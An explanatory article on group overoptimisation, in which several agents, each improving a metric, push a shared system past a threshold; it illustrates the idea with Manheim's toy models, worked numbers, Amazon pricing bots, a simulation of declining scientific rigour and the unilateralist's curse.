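# Group overoptimisation: how several agents together push a shared system past the point where their metrics hold

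## What group overoptimisation is

Group overoptimisation happens when several agents each improve a metric and together push a shared system into a state where the metric no longer measures what it used to, even though no agent does enough to cause harm alone. The agents can be people, firms or computer programs. David Manheim named this failure in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

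Suppose six teachers at a school want parents to know what their children are doing, so each sends home two messages a week and keeps a list of them. The parents read everything if they get no more than ten messages a week, but leave most of them unopened if they get more. Two messages from one teacher help. But twelve messages from six teachers leave the parents knowing less than they would if three of the teachers sent nothing, even though every teacher's list shows that both messages went out.

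### Goodhart's law and the extremal region

The teachers' goal is to keep parents informed. They cannot see what the parents know, so they use the messages they tick off as a metric, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Overoptimisation means improving a metric beyond the point where doing so still serves the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) counts it as overoptimisation whether further effort becomes useless or does damage.

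Which of these happens depends partly on how often the gap between metric and goal is very large, according to results reviewed in the 2025 paper *Take Goodhart Seriously*. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme gaps, a very high score still usually means a good outcome, and pushing the metric remains worthwhile. As extreme gaps become relatively more common, the correlation between metric and goal at high scores falls to zero, and pushing the metric becomes pointless. Beyond that, the correlation turns negative, and each further gain in the metric lowers the expected value of the goal.

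The general name for all this is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy. His claim was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody leans on it for purposes of control. Most people know a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant thought that writers had stretched the term until its meaning was unclear, so they sorted the cases by mechanism:

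- Regressional: anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck and measurement error, so the top scorers turn out somewhat worse than their scores.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into states unlike those in which people observed the link between metric and goal, and the link fails there.
- Causal: somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the connection between metric and goal, as a teacher does who raises marks without teaching anything.
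- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own distorts or exploits the metric that somebody else relies on.

Group overoptimisation depends mainly on the extremal mechanism. Scott Garrabrant illustrates it with height in basketball, an example Manheim reprints in the forum post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*. Height helps a player, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. States like his make up the extremal region, which people rarely or never saw before optimisation began and in which the usual relation between metric and goal fails.

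Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways for this to happen. In the first, an agent uses an approximate model that fits the available data but becomes less accurate outside the range of that data. Their example is a machine-learning system that fits a simple curve because the more complicated terms are too small to notice in the range observed. As an invented illustration, suppose the true benefit of x units of effort is 10x − 0.1x². Someone who has only seen values of x up to 5 will find that 10x is accurate to within about 5 per cent (50 against a true 47.5), and will conclude that each unit of effort adds the same benefit. But the benefit peaks at 50 units and falls to zero at 100, where the simple formula gives 1,000. The same relationship held throughout, and a more careful fit might have revealed it.

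In a regime change, the system itself, or the instrument that measures it, behaves differently past a threshold, so a relation can be correct below the threshold and useless above it. In the paper's first example, an instrument in winds beyond its design tolerance may read systematically low, so its highest readings go with more damage than one would expect from the lower readings. In the second, wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the surface affects the flow. Measurements taken below the boundary would not reveal this change, however many there were.

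It is a regime change when parents give up after ten messages. If they had instead skimmed a little more carelessly with each extra message, the teachers' mistake would have been relying on an approximate model.

### Accidental steering

Garrabrant first listed the four mechanisms in a forum post, and he and Manheim expanded the list into a joint paper in early 2018. They left most of the dynamics among several agents for later. Manheim took those up in his own post the same year, though he said he had not yet turned his examples into formal models. The post names five ways in which agents cause optimisation failures for one another. The first is "(accidental) steering", in which one agent changes a system in ways that another did not anticipate and so causes an overoptimisation failure for that other agent. In one example, the system changes through "a combination of actors' otherwise benign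 influences".

That example became the model called "Group Overoptimization" in Manheim's preprint of October 2018, which the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* published in 2019. The paper defines accidental steering as occurring when multiple agents alter a system in ways that at least one of them does not anticipate, and so create one of the failures already known from single agents. This definition no longer mentions a victim, so it can include cases where every agent helps cause the failure and is also harmed by it.

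Manheim argues that agents fail to anticipate one another because they cannot carry full models of each other, and he uses poker to show how quickly the problem grows. Even without betting, Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 × 10¹² possible situations for two players and 3.3 × 10¹⁵ for three. Betting adds more, because each player must infer the others' cards from their bets and allow for bluffs. Most real systems are messier than poker, so agents simplify, often by treating everyone else's behaviour as noise. Such an agent can learn how its metric relates to its goal while the others are doing little, then keep relying on that relation when they all optimise at once.

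Group overoptimisation is a form of accidental steering in which the agents' influences add up past a threshold that none could cross alone. Manheim writes this as a sum that exceeds the threshold *a* although each term is smaller than *a*. He adds that closely related goals can worsen the problem, even when they are aligned. His four failure modes besides accidental steering are coordination failure, in which agents with compatible goals clash; adversarial optimisation, in which one agent exploits the gaps in another's model; input spoofing and filtering, in which an agent feeds another false or selected evidence; and goal co-option, in which an agent controls the system that another runs on or relies on.

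### What counts as a case

An event is group overoptimisation if it meets three conditions:

1. No agent's influence is large enough to cross the threshold alone.
2. The agents' combined influence does cross it.
3. The metrics that the agents act on fail to show the harm, or stop tracking the goal.

The conditions about size restate Manheim's inequalities. The condition about metrics follows his general definition of a multi-agent failure, in which an agent hurts its own outcome because of what others do. This happens either when its objective no longer matches its goal or when the learned relation between actions, metric and goal has changed. The agents need not be malicious, and the whole system need not break down. It is enough that agents that could have done well do badly by their own standards. The teachers meet these conditions because each sent two messages, below the limit of ten,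 but together they sent twelve, and all six lists were complete.

Overoptimisation that one agent can cause alone does not count as group overoptimisation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised an agent increasingly hard against a reward model, a program that imitates human judgements of quality. The score kept rising while true performance peaked and then fell. Another reward model, standing in for human judges, measured true performance, so the result applies to deployed systems only by inference. Testing that agent alone against the better standard could have revealed the problem, whereas testing one teacher alone never would.

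Deliberate manipulation also falls outside group overoptimisation. Some electricity markets set prices with an optimisation program whose criteria are public, so the owner of a power plant or power line can schedule maintenance to make the program produce prices that suit them. Manheim says that the energy company Enron did this legally. He also cites "momentum ignition" in finance, where traders make trades to trick others into buying or selling, then profit from the price change. In both cases, the manipulator understands the system better than the victims do and intends to gain from it, and the manipulator's own metric keeps working.

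The tragedy of the commons is harder to distinguish from group overoptimisation. It concerns a common-pool resource, one that many can draw on and where what one takes is lost to the others. In the classic version, each herder knows that another cow will damage the shared pasture but adds it anyway, because the herder keeps the gain and the others bear most of the loss. Precise figures on the state of the grass would not change the herder's reasons. The six teachers, however, would have every reason to agree on a rota if they learned that parents stop reading after ten messages. Asking what the agents would do with full information is therefore a fair way to tell ignorance from conflict of interest.

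Real cases mix group overoptimisation with the tragedy of the commons, as Manheim's main example does. Groups fish in several regions, each sees only its local fish, and the population collapses once the total catch passes a threshold. He adds that such groups are typically selfish rather than collaborating, which makes the dynamics more extreme. A case with selfish users can still meet the three conditions, provided that their own metrics failed to show the coming collapse or no longer meant what they used to. If every user could foresee the collapse from an accurate metric and kept going anyway, the case is only a tragedy of the commons.

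### An old problem under a new name

A reader also used fishing to challenge the idea. Commenting on another of Manheim's posts, *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, the reader pointed out that overfishing would occur even if everyone knew exactly what it would lead to, and asked how the new categories related to existing academic work. The reader added that game theory makes unrealistic assumptions, but that these seem tolerable in simple settings, and that political science and law must have dealt with the rest. On this view, coordination failure looks like a large prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, though all would gain if everyone cooperated. The reader was less sure about accidental steering, which was new to them, though they would not have been surprised to learn of earlier work on it. They granted that agents who do not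 know what the others are doing differ from the users of a classic commons.

The reply conceded that there was "a ton of work" on some of these failures in certain settings, in public policy, economics, law, business studies and evolutionary theory, but said that tracing the connections would need another paper, of uncertain value for applied work on AI coordination. The commenter thought that about twenty literature reviews would cover most of it. Manheim had given a more substantial answer on game theory in the post itself. He wrote that it assumes rational agents who update their beliefs perfectly and all know one another's objectives, and he considers both assumptions impossible in practice.

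The objection is right that the phenomenon is old. *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* (2010) had already observed that many transport, logistic and production systems are most efficient at or near the point of breakdown, so optimisation tends to make them unstable. Less of the idea appears in research on the commons. Manheim cites Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, for the point that users can limit overuse only when they anticipate or notice a conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism. In group overoptimisation, the agents fail to notice the conflict, and Manheim adds that this failure lies in the metric each agent steers by.

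Few later writers seem to have adopted the term. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the journal article among its references. But *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still uses the older classification, Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms, in its account of Goodhart's law. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies the problems differently. Its "destabilising dynamics" include phase transitions and distributional shift (a change in conditions away from those an agent learned in), which are close to the threshold and the extremal region. Its three main failure modes, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, are miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The six teachers would fall under miscoordination, which there means a failure to cooperate despite shared goals.

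*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. For systems under one organisation's control, it has two categories of failure in the interaction between agents. The first covers breakdowns of coordination, such as misread messages and botched handoffs. The second covers errors, false beliefs, sensitive data or malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. The teachers would be harder to place in this framework, because none of them misread a colleague or passed on a mistake.

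## Two models of the failure, worked with numbers

The six teachers together passed a limit that none of them could have reached alone. How much harm this does, and what it takes to undo it, depends on what happens to the goal beyond the limit. Manheim describes this with two toy models, Model 1.1 and Model 1.2, but gives no numbers for either, so the numbers in the worked examples are invented.

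### Model 1.1: the metric turns against the goal

Model 1.1 is the one Manheim titled "Group Overoptimization". In print it looks like this:

Mᵢ = Gᵢ, where Mᵢ ≤ a

Mᵢ = Mᵢ(a) − Gᵢ, where Mᵢ > a

The symbols have these meanings:

- i stands for any one of the agents.
- Mᵢ is that agent's metric, and Gᵢ is its goal.
- a is the threshold, so the extremal region is everything above a.
- Mᵢ(a) is the value of the metric at the threshold. Manheim does not define it separately, but the natural reading is that it equals a.
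- αᵢ, in the conditions attached to the equation, is the amount by which agent i can move the metric. Each αᵢ is below a, but their sum is above it.

The model works only if the metric is a shared total that all the agents increase, although the subscript on Mᵢ suggests that each agent has a private metric. If Mᵢ counted only agent i's own contribution, it could never exceed a, because no αᵢ does, and the second line of the equation would never apply. Manheim's wording allows the shared reading, since he writes that each agent can influence "the metric" by αᵢ.

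The equation also expresses the metric in terms of the goal, so it has to be rearranged to show what happens to the goal as agents raise the metric. Up to the threshold, the two are equal. Above it, the second line becomes Gᵢ = a − Mᵢ, which is negative because Mᵢ is greater than a. So the goal climbs to a, drops to just below zero as soon as the total passes a, and then falls by one for every further unit that any agent adds. Manheim describes the change as a reversal of direction, which suggests a gradual decline rather than this sudden drop.

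Suppose the threshold is 10 and each agent adds 3. The first three agents raise the metric to 3, 6 and 9, and the goal rises with it. The fourth takes the metric to 12 and the goal to −2, and the fifth takes them to 15 and −5. Setting the goal to 2a − Mᵢ above the threshold removes the sudden drop, so that the goal declines from 10 at the same rate as it rose.

| Agents | Metric (shared total) | Goal, as printed | Goal, smooth decline |
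|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | −2 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | −5 | 5 |

In both versions, the metric rises by 3 with every agent and the regime changes at 10, but a small excess does different amounts of damage. In the printed version, any crossing leaves the agents worse off than if nobody had done anything, since the goal starts at zero. With a smooth decline, the goal doesn't fall below zero until a seventh agent brings the total to 21. But the smooth version is harder to notice. Anyone who checks the goal will spot a fall from 9 to −2, while a fall from 9 to 8 could be mistaken for bad luck.

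The number of agents also determines whether one of them can fix the failure by withdrawing. With four agents, if any one withdraws, the total falls back to 9 and the goal rises from −2 to 9. With five, one withdrawal still leaves the total at 12 and the goal at −2, so two have to withdraw. With ten, seven have to withdraw.

Removing agents one at a time is therefore an unreliable way to find a culprit. The agents all behave identically, whether there are four or five of them. With four, the system recovers when any one leaves, so each appears to be the cause. None appears to be the cause when there are five, because the system stays broken if only one leaves.

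### Model 1.2: no agent can see the total

Manheim calls Model 1.2 "Catastrophic Threshold Failure":

Mᵢ = xᵢ

Gᵢ = a + Σxᵢ, where Σxᵢ ≤ T

Gᵢ = a − Σxᵢ, where Σxᵢ > T

Here xᵢ is a variable that agent i controls, Σxᵢ is the sum of all the agents' variables, and T is the threshold. The letter a now stands for a constant, the value of the goal when nobody does anything. The right-hand side of the goal equation is the same for every agent, so they all share one goal, and Manheim describes them as collaborating. But each agent's metric covers only its own variable.

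Let a be 0 and T be 10, and let five agents each set their variable to 2. The total and the goal are both 10, the highest value the goal can reach. If each agent then raises its variable to 2.1, every metric improves by 5 per cent, the total rises to 10.5, and the goal falls from 10 to −10.5.

Whether that drop counts as catastrophic depends on the constant a. If a were 100, the same nudge would take the goal from 110 to 89.5. The drop would still be 20.5, but that is less than a fifth of 110.

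An agent in Model 1.1 can read the total but misjudges what it means, so telling it that the limit is 10 would be enough. This would not be enough in Model 1.2, because an agent that knows the limit and its own value of 2.1 still cannot tell whether the group is at 9 or at 11. One agent could bring the total back to 10 by lowering its variable from 2.1 to 1.6, but it would have to give up nearly a quarter of its own metric to make room for increases it cannot see.

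Manheim suggests that agents might end up in this position because, without coordination, each will probably find it easier and more rewarding to push on a variable that no other agent is pushing yet. Agents who spread out like this avoid interfering with each other, but they also lose track of each other, and an inspector who checks each variable for overuse will find none.

Model 1.2 as printed allows a single agent to cross the threshold alone by setting its own variable to 11. To describe group overoptimisation, the model also needs the condition from Model 1.1 that each agent's influence is smaller than the threshold. The example with five agents at 2.1 meets this condition.

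### Why individual restraint may not be enough

Keeping every agent below its maximum effort does not always prevent the failure. If the five agents of Model 1.1 each work at 80 per cent of full effort, each adds 2.4 instead of 3. The total is then 12 and the goal is −2, which is worse than if all five had stayed idle.

If n agents would each add 3 at full effort, the largest share of that effort that keeps the total within 10 is 10 ÷ (3n), which is 83 per cent for four agents, 67 per cent for five and 33 per cent for ten. Four agents working at 80 per cent are therefore safe, with a total of 9.6. If a fifth joins at 80 per cent, the total rises to 12 and passes the threshold, even though the newcomer is as careful as the others and none of them changed anything. To choose a safe level, an agent needs to know how many others there are, how hard they are working and where the threshold lies.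 Real agents seldom know the threshold exactly.

Manheim discusses restraint among approaches that limit optimisation. Satisficing means accepting an outcome that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. His example is Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, which ranks its options and then picks at random from the top portion instead of always taking the first. He thinks such methods can help prevent accidental overoptimisation, but don't protect against agents that exploit others or against systemic failures that come from interaction.

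The arithmetic suggests that each half of his view is right for groups of a different size, although the two halves seem to contradict each other because group overoptimisation is accidental and also comes from interaction. In another invented case, each quantiliser's top options would add 2, 2.5 or 3 to the shared total, and it picks among them with equal chances. Three such agents can never exceed the limit of 10. Four stay within it in 50 of the 81 combinations, or about 62 per cent. Five stay within it only if all of them pick 2, which is one chance in 243. Choosing at random makes each agent milder on average but gives it no information about the others.

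In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a single agent that optimises a flawed proxy, a metric in the sense used here. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designer wants. Random or simple behaviour is safe in their setting because the danger comes from the agent's competence.

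But they also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that maximises λ times its proxy reward minus a penalty for straying from a default way of behaving. λ measures optimisation pressure, so a small λ keeps the agent close to the default. However little information the proxy is allowed to contain, there is some proxy and some λ with which the agent does better than it could if it knew nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. The theorem needs only the mild condition that some of the best uninformed ways of behaving may in fact be better than others.

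This result establishes that a suitable proxy and a suitable level of pressure exist for one agent, but it does not show how to find them or cover every flawed proxy. Extending it to groups is an inference. For each agent, the others are part of the environment, so a level of pressure that works well alongside three other agents may fail alongside four, as 80 per cent effort does in Model 1.1. It seems reasonable to infer that the limit would have to apply to the whole group's pressure, but Marklund and colleagues do not prove this.

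They also point out that limiting an agent's capability limits the good it can do, and suggest that designers could instead keep correcting the proxy while the agent works. This feedback would help a group notice that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one lowers the goal in both of Manheim's models, but it would not show which agents should cut back or by how much.

### The Amazon pricing bots

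Manheim illustrates Model 1.2 with several real or simulated cases, including overfishing. Two others have enough published detail to compare with the equations. The simpler one is a price spiral that the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

A member of Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices of the two new copies for days and worked out how the sellers' software set them. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

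Each rule makes some sense on its own. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the other sellers. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed to charge more than that copy would cost. It had far more customer ratings, so it could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a trusted seller.

Multiplying the two factors gives 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, so each full round raised both prices by about 26.8 per cent. After n rounds, a price is 1.2684ⁿ times its starting value, which grows without limit. The prices would have shrunk towards zero if the product had been below 1, and stayed constant if it had been exactly 1. Since profnath undercut by only 0.17 per cent, almost any markup by bordeebook would have made the prices climb.

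According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, the more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95 when Eisen's laboratory first saw it. The price peaked on 18 April 2011 at 10.78 times that amount, which matches 1.2684 to the tenth power, so the laboratory had seen the last ten rounds of increases. The next day, profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook followed with $134.97. If the earlier climb had started from about the same level, it would have taken some 41 rounds, or roughly six weeks, to reach the prices the laboratory first saw.

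This partly fits the definition of group overoptimisation. Neither rule could have kept raising prices by itself, because 1.270589 times a fixed price is also a fixed price. Each program also held its metric, the ratio to its rival's price, at the value its owner chose, while any hope of selling a book disappeared.

But the case has no threshold like the one in Manheim's models, where harm begins once a total passes T. The prices were climbing at the same rate at $200 as at $20 million. They climbed because the product of the two factors exceeded 1, which the sellers had fixed when they chose their rules. The influences also multiply here instead of adding up, and each program reacts to the other's last move, whereas the agents in Models 1.1 and 1.2 do not react to each other. Manheim uses the case only to show that runaway dynamics can occur even in very simple systems.

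The difference matters in practice because one seller could have stopped the escalation alone. Eisen noted that neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced. If profnath had refused to go above $200, bordeebook would have stopped at $254.12. Resetting the price once without changing the rules worked less well. Anderson (2011) reported in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that the book was back up to $237.19 by 23 April.

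### Declining rigour in simulated laboratories

The other case is a computer simulation in *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016), which tests whether pressure to publish could lower the quality of research even if no scientist ever cheats. Manheim cites this work as an instance of the failure, in which academics find new ways to degrade statistical rigour.

The simulation has 100 laboratories. Each has a power, W, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and puts some effort, e, into rigorous methods, on a scale from 1 to 100. Effort reduces false positives, which are findings of effects that do not exist. The false-positive rate is W ÷ (1 + (1 − W)e). The laboratories begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a rate of 5 per cent. But effort also takes time. A laboratory with an effort of 75 has a 62.5 per cent chance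 of starting a study at each step, while one with an effort of 1 always starts one. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals accept every positive finding on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

In the selection stage of each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the most credit from publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits the founder's methods with occasional small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation for a million steps, 50 times for each setting.

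When they held effort constant and let power evolve, laboratories ended up declaring every hypothesis true. They considered this unrealistic, since institutions can check some aspects of power, so they fixed power at 0.8 and let effort evolve. Effort then collapsed and false positives multiplied. If effort falls all the way to 1, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 67 per cent.

The same formulas show why selection favours low effort. Given 1,000 chances to start a study, a laboratory with an effort of 75 publishes about 78 positive findings on new hypotheses, of which 50 are true and 28 false. A laboratory with an effort of 1 publishes 680, almost nine times as many, of which 80 are true and 600 false. It makes more true discoveries, but 88 per cent of these published findings are false, compared with 36 per cent at the first laboratory, and readers cannot tell which ones.

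In Smaldino and McElreath's model, having other laboratories repeat published studies slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. Effort fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications and the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times what the finding had earned it. Some careless laboratories are lucky enough not to be caught, and because they publish so much, the most successful laboratories come from among them and go on to start new laboratories.

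The central result has held up. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes a new version of the program, whose programmer worked from the published description without looking at the original code. It produced the same decline, and the false-positive rate again reached 0.67. It also exposed a mistake in the original program, in which a laboratory's own tendency to replicate had no influence on what it did. Once Kohrt and colleagues corrected this, replication first rose to nearly 100 per cent of studies, because quick, careless replications were easy to publish, and then fell again as careless new research became more rewarding. Smaldino and McElreath's *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* (2023) acknowledges the error and leaves the conclusions unchanged.

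As an illustration of Manheim's models, the simulation lacks a threshold at which a sound literature suddenly turns bad. The false-positive rate rises smoothly as effort falls, to 20 per cent at an effort of 15 and 40 per cent at 5. One laboratory's carelessness also does not change how reliable another's findings are, so the damage to the literature is the sum of individual failings. Contrary to Manheim's description, nobody in the simulation finds new ways to do anything. Methods vary at random, and selection determines which ones spread.

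Individual restraint fares worse here than in Model 1.1, where a careful agent achieves too little. A careful laboratory publishes about a ninth as much as a careless one and leaves few successors, so competition gradually removes restraint. Later studies have therefore tried remedies from outside the laboratories. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) reproduced the decline and then added random audits to the simulation. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) examined changes to how researchers publish and how funders award grants.

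Full information also seems unlikely to fix the problem in this case. Smaldino and McElreath describe a conflict of interest between individual scientists and science as a whole, and present evidence that advice alone does not resolve it. Statisticians have urged researchers to increase the power of their studies since 1962. Yet across 44 reviews of work in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011, the average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, with no sign of improvement. These figures show that standards stayed low, not that they fell as they do in the simulation. But they suggest that the scientists' problem is closer to the herders' than to the teachers', since fifty years of warnings did not change how scientists worked.

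## Why shared goals can make the failure worse

Manheim claims that aligned goals, which the agents share or which rise and fall together, can also make accidental steering worse. This is less obvious than the harm to science in the simulation, where the laboratories compete with one another. Manheim's earlier post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, calls the case of aligned goals "particularly worrisome".

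Neither text explains why shared goals would make the failure worse, and most people would expect the opposite, since agents who want the same thing have nothing to fight over. Four mechanisms could make the claim true. In each, the shared goal does damage only because the agents lack information, usually about one another.

### Pushes that add up

Suppose each of N agents pushes a system one unit up or one unit down, with equal chances. The total averages zero, but on any one occasion it can land well away from zero. Its standard deviation, the square root of its variance, measures how far it typically lands. Let c be the correlation between any two agents' pushes, so that c is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always go the same way. The variance of the total is then:

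N + N(N − 1)c

The first term is the sum of the agents' own variances, which are 1 each. The second adds c for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents.

With 100 agents, the typical displacement is 10 if c is 0, about 33 if c is 0.1, and 100 if c is 1. Suppose the extremal region is everything more than 30 units from zero. Independent agents end up there about twice in a thousand attempts. If c is 0.1 and the totals roughly follow a normal distribution, the agents end up there more than a third of the time, even though any two of them still look almost unrelated. If c is 1, they end up there every time.

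The difference grows as agents are added. The typical displacement of 10,000 independent agents is 100, or 0.01 units per agent, compared with 0.1 for 100 agents. If c is 0.1, the displacement of 10,000 agents is about 3,160, which is still nearly a third of a unit per agent. So if a system's capacity grows in proportion to its number of users, adding independent users makes it safer, but adding correlated users makes it almost no safer.

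Shared goals tend to raise c, because agents who want the same result and read the same news often push the same way. Investment funds do this when they hold the same positions and all have to sell at once. When agents have opposed goals, their efforts partly cancel out.

Still, displacement isn't always harmful. If the threshold is 200 units away and the goal lies in the same direction, a hundred agents pushing together are doing what their designers hoped for. Shared goals also don't always produce a positive correlation, because agents who can see each other's moves can compensate for them. A correlation of just −1/99 would always keep the total of 100 agents at exactly zero.

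### Five agents each do the whole job

A shared goal can also lead each agent to supply all the effort the whole group should supply. Suppose the agents know only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. The goal equals the total effort if the total stays within the threshold, and minus the total otherwise.

An agent who believes it is alone and supplies x passes the threshold with probability x/20. It can therefore expect x(1 − x/20) − x(x/20), which simplifies to x − x²/10. This is highest when x is 5, where the agent expects 2.5. The choice is sensible and even cautious, since it leaves a 75 per cent chance of staying safe. But if several agents reason like this about the same system, their efforts add up:

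| Agents | Total effort | Chance of passing the threshold | Average value of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 75% | −7.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 100% | −25 |

The best total is 5 however many agents there are, so five agents should supply 1 each. If each supplies 5 to the same system, the total is 25. They are mistaken about how many of them there are, and this matters only because they share a goal. Five agents with unrelated goals in five separate systems could each supply 5 and expect 2.5.

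Manheim's paper includes a related model without a threshold, which he classes as a coordination failure. Agents with identical goals bid for a fixed resource, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. Suppose two agents have 10 units of money each. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 left to spend on using it. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left, so the higher bids gain nothing for the agents' shared goal.

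### One agent's optimism can commit the group

In 1859, a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits before him. The animals multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives this as one example of a situation where any one of several agents can take a step that affects all of them.

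In their model, N agents consider an initiative whose true value to everyone is V\*. Each agent's estimate is V\* plus an independent random error, and each acts if its own estimate is positive. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, so a single agent holds back with probability F(−V\*), and all N hold back with probability F(−V\*)ᴺ. The chance that somebody acts is therefore:

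P = 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ

If the initiative is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, P is 16 per cent for one agent, 58 per cent for five and 82 per cent for ten. The agents are unselfish and their estimates are correct on average, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise as the group grows. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an object's value is likely to win it. The bias is reversed when any one member can block a decision, because the most pessimistic member then decides the outcome.

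This differs from group overoptimisation as defined earlier, because a single agent can do the damage alone, but it can describe the last step of such a failure. Once three agents in Model 1.1 have brought the total to 9, any further agent can take it past the threshold of 10, so the most optimistic one determines the outcome for everybody.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways for agents to counter the curse. The most direct is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. That can be slow, the agents may not know who the others are, and discussion can't resolve some disagreements. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish something that could help make a weapon.

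Another remedy is to require a higher estimate before acting. Each agent asks what the initiative is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest in the group. Suppose the true values of initiatives, like the errors, are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two agents should then act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. With a bar of 1, the chance that four agents launch an initiative worth −1 falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while they still launch one worth +1 in 94 per cent of cases. To set the bar, each agent needs to know or estimate how many others there are.

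Agents can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They can follow existing laws and customs, or set up a new procedure, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules. They can also hold a majority vote, which reduces the chance of a harmful decision from 58 per cent to 3 per cent in the example with five agents. Letting one arbitrarily chosen agent decide, such as the tallest, would reduce it to 16 per cent, the figure for one agent acting alone. If a vote is impractical, each agent can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority in favour.

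The objection that Bostrom and colleagues take most seriously is that lone dissidents seem to have done a great deal of good in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have stayed silent if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, stresses Bostrom and colleagues' admission that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Their answer to the objection is that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it.

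A more technical objection is that agents who really share a goal would not act on their own estimates alone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this case with a group of scientists who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. One scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others follow their own impressions, their silence means they all think publication would be harmful. Suppose there are five scientists, publication is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist's impression is right 75 per cent of the time. A scientist with a favourable impression who takes the others' silence into account should put the chance that publication is good at only 1 in 28.

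But if everyone reasons this way and always stays silent, silence stops being evidence, and each scientist should go back to trusting their original impression. In the post's solution, scientists with a favourable impression decide at random whether to publish. In a group of 15, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15 per cent of the time. The post's formulas then give a 43 per cent chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper, compared with 99 per cent if they all follow their impressions and 2 per cent if they confer and take a majority vote.

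### One method, one set of errors

Agents with the same goal have a good reason to use the same method, the one that serves the goal best, but then they also share its errors. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. The usual worry is that a sudden shock will defeat everyone's method at once, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared method can do harm even without a shock.

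In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Greater accuracy improves the expected first choice from the pool, and a perfectly accurate method would always produce the true order. The theorem needs two further conditions:

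- If two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either one is still better, on average, than the second candidate in the same ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are then left.

Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer no matter what its rival does, even though both firms would do better if they both used human evaluators.

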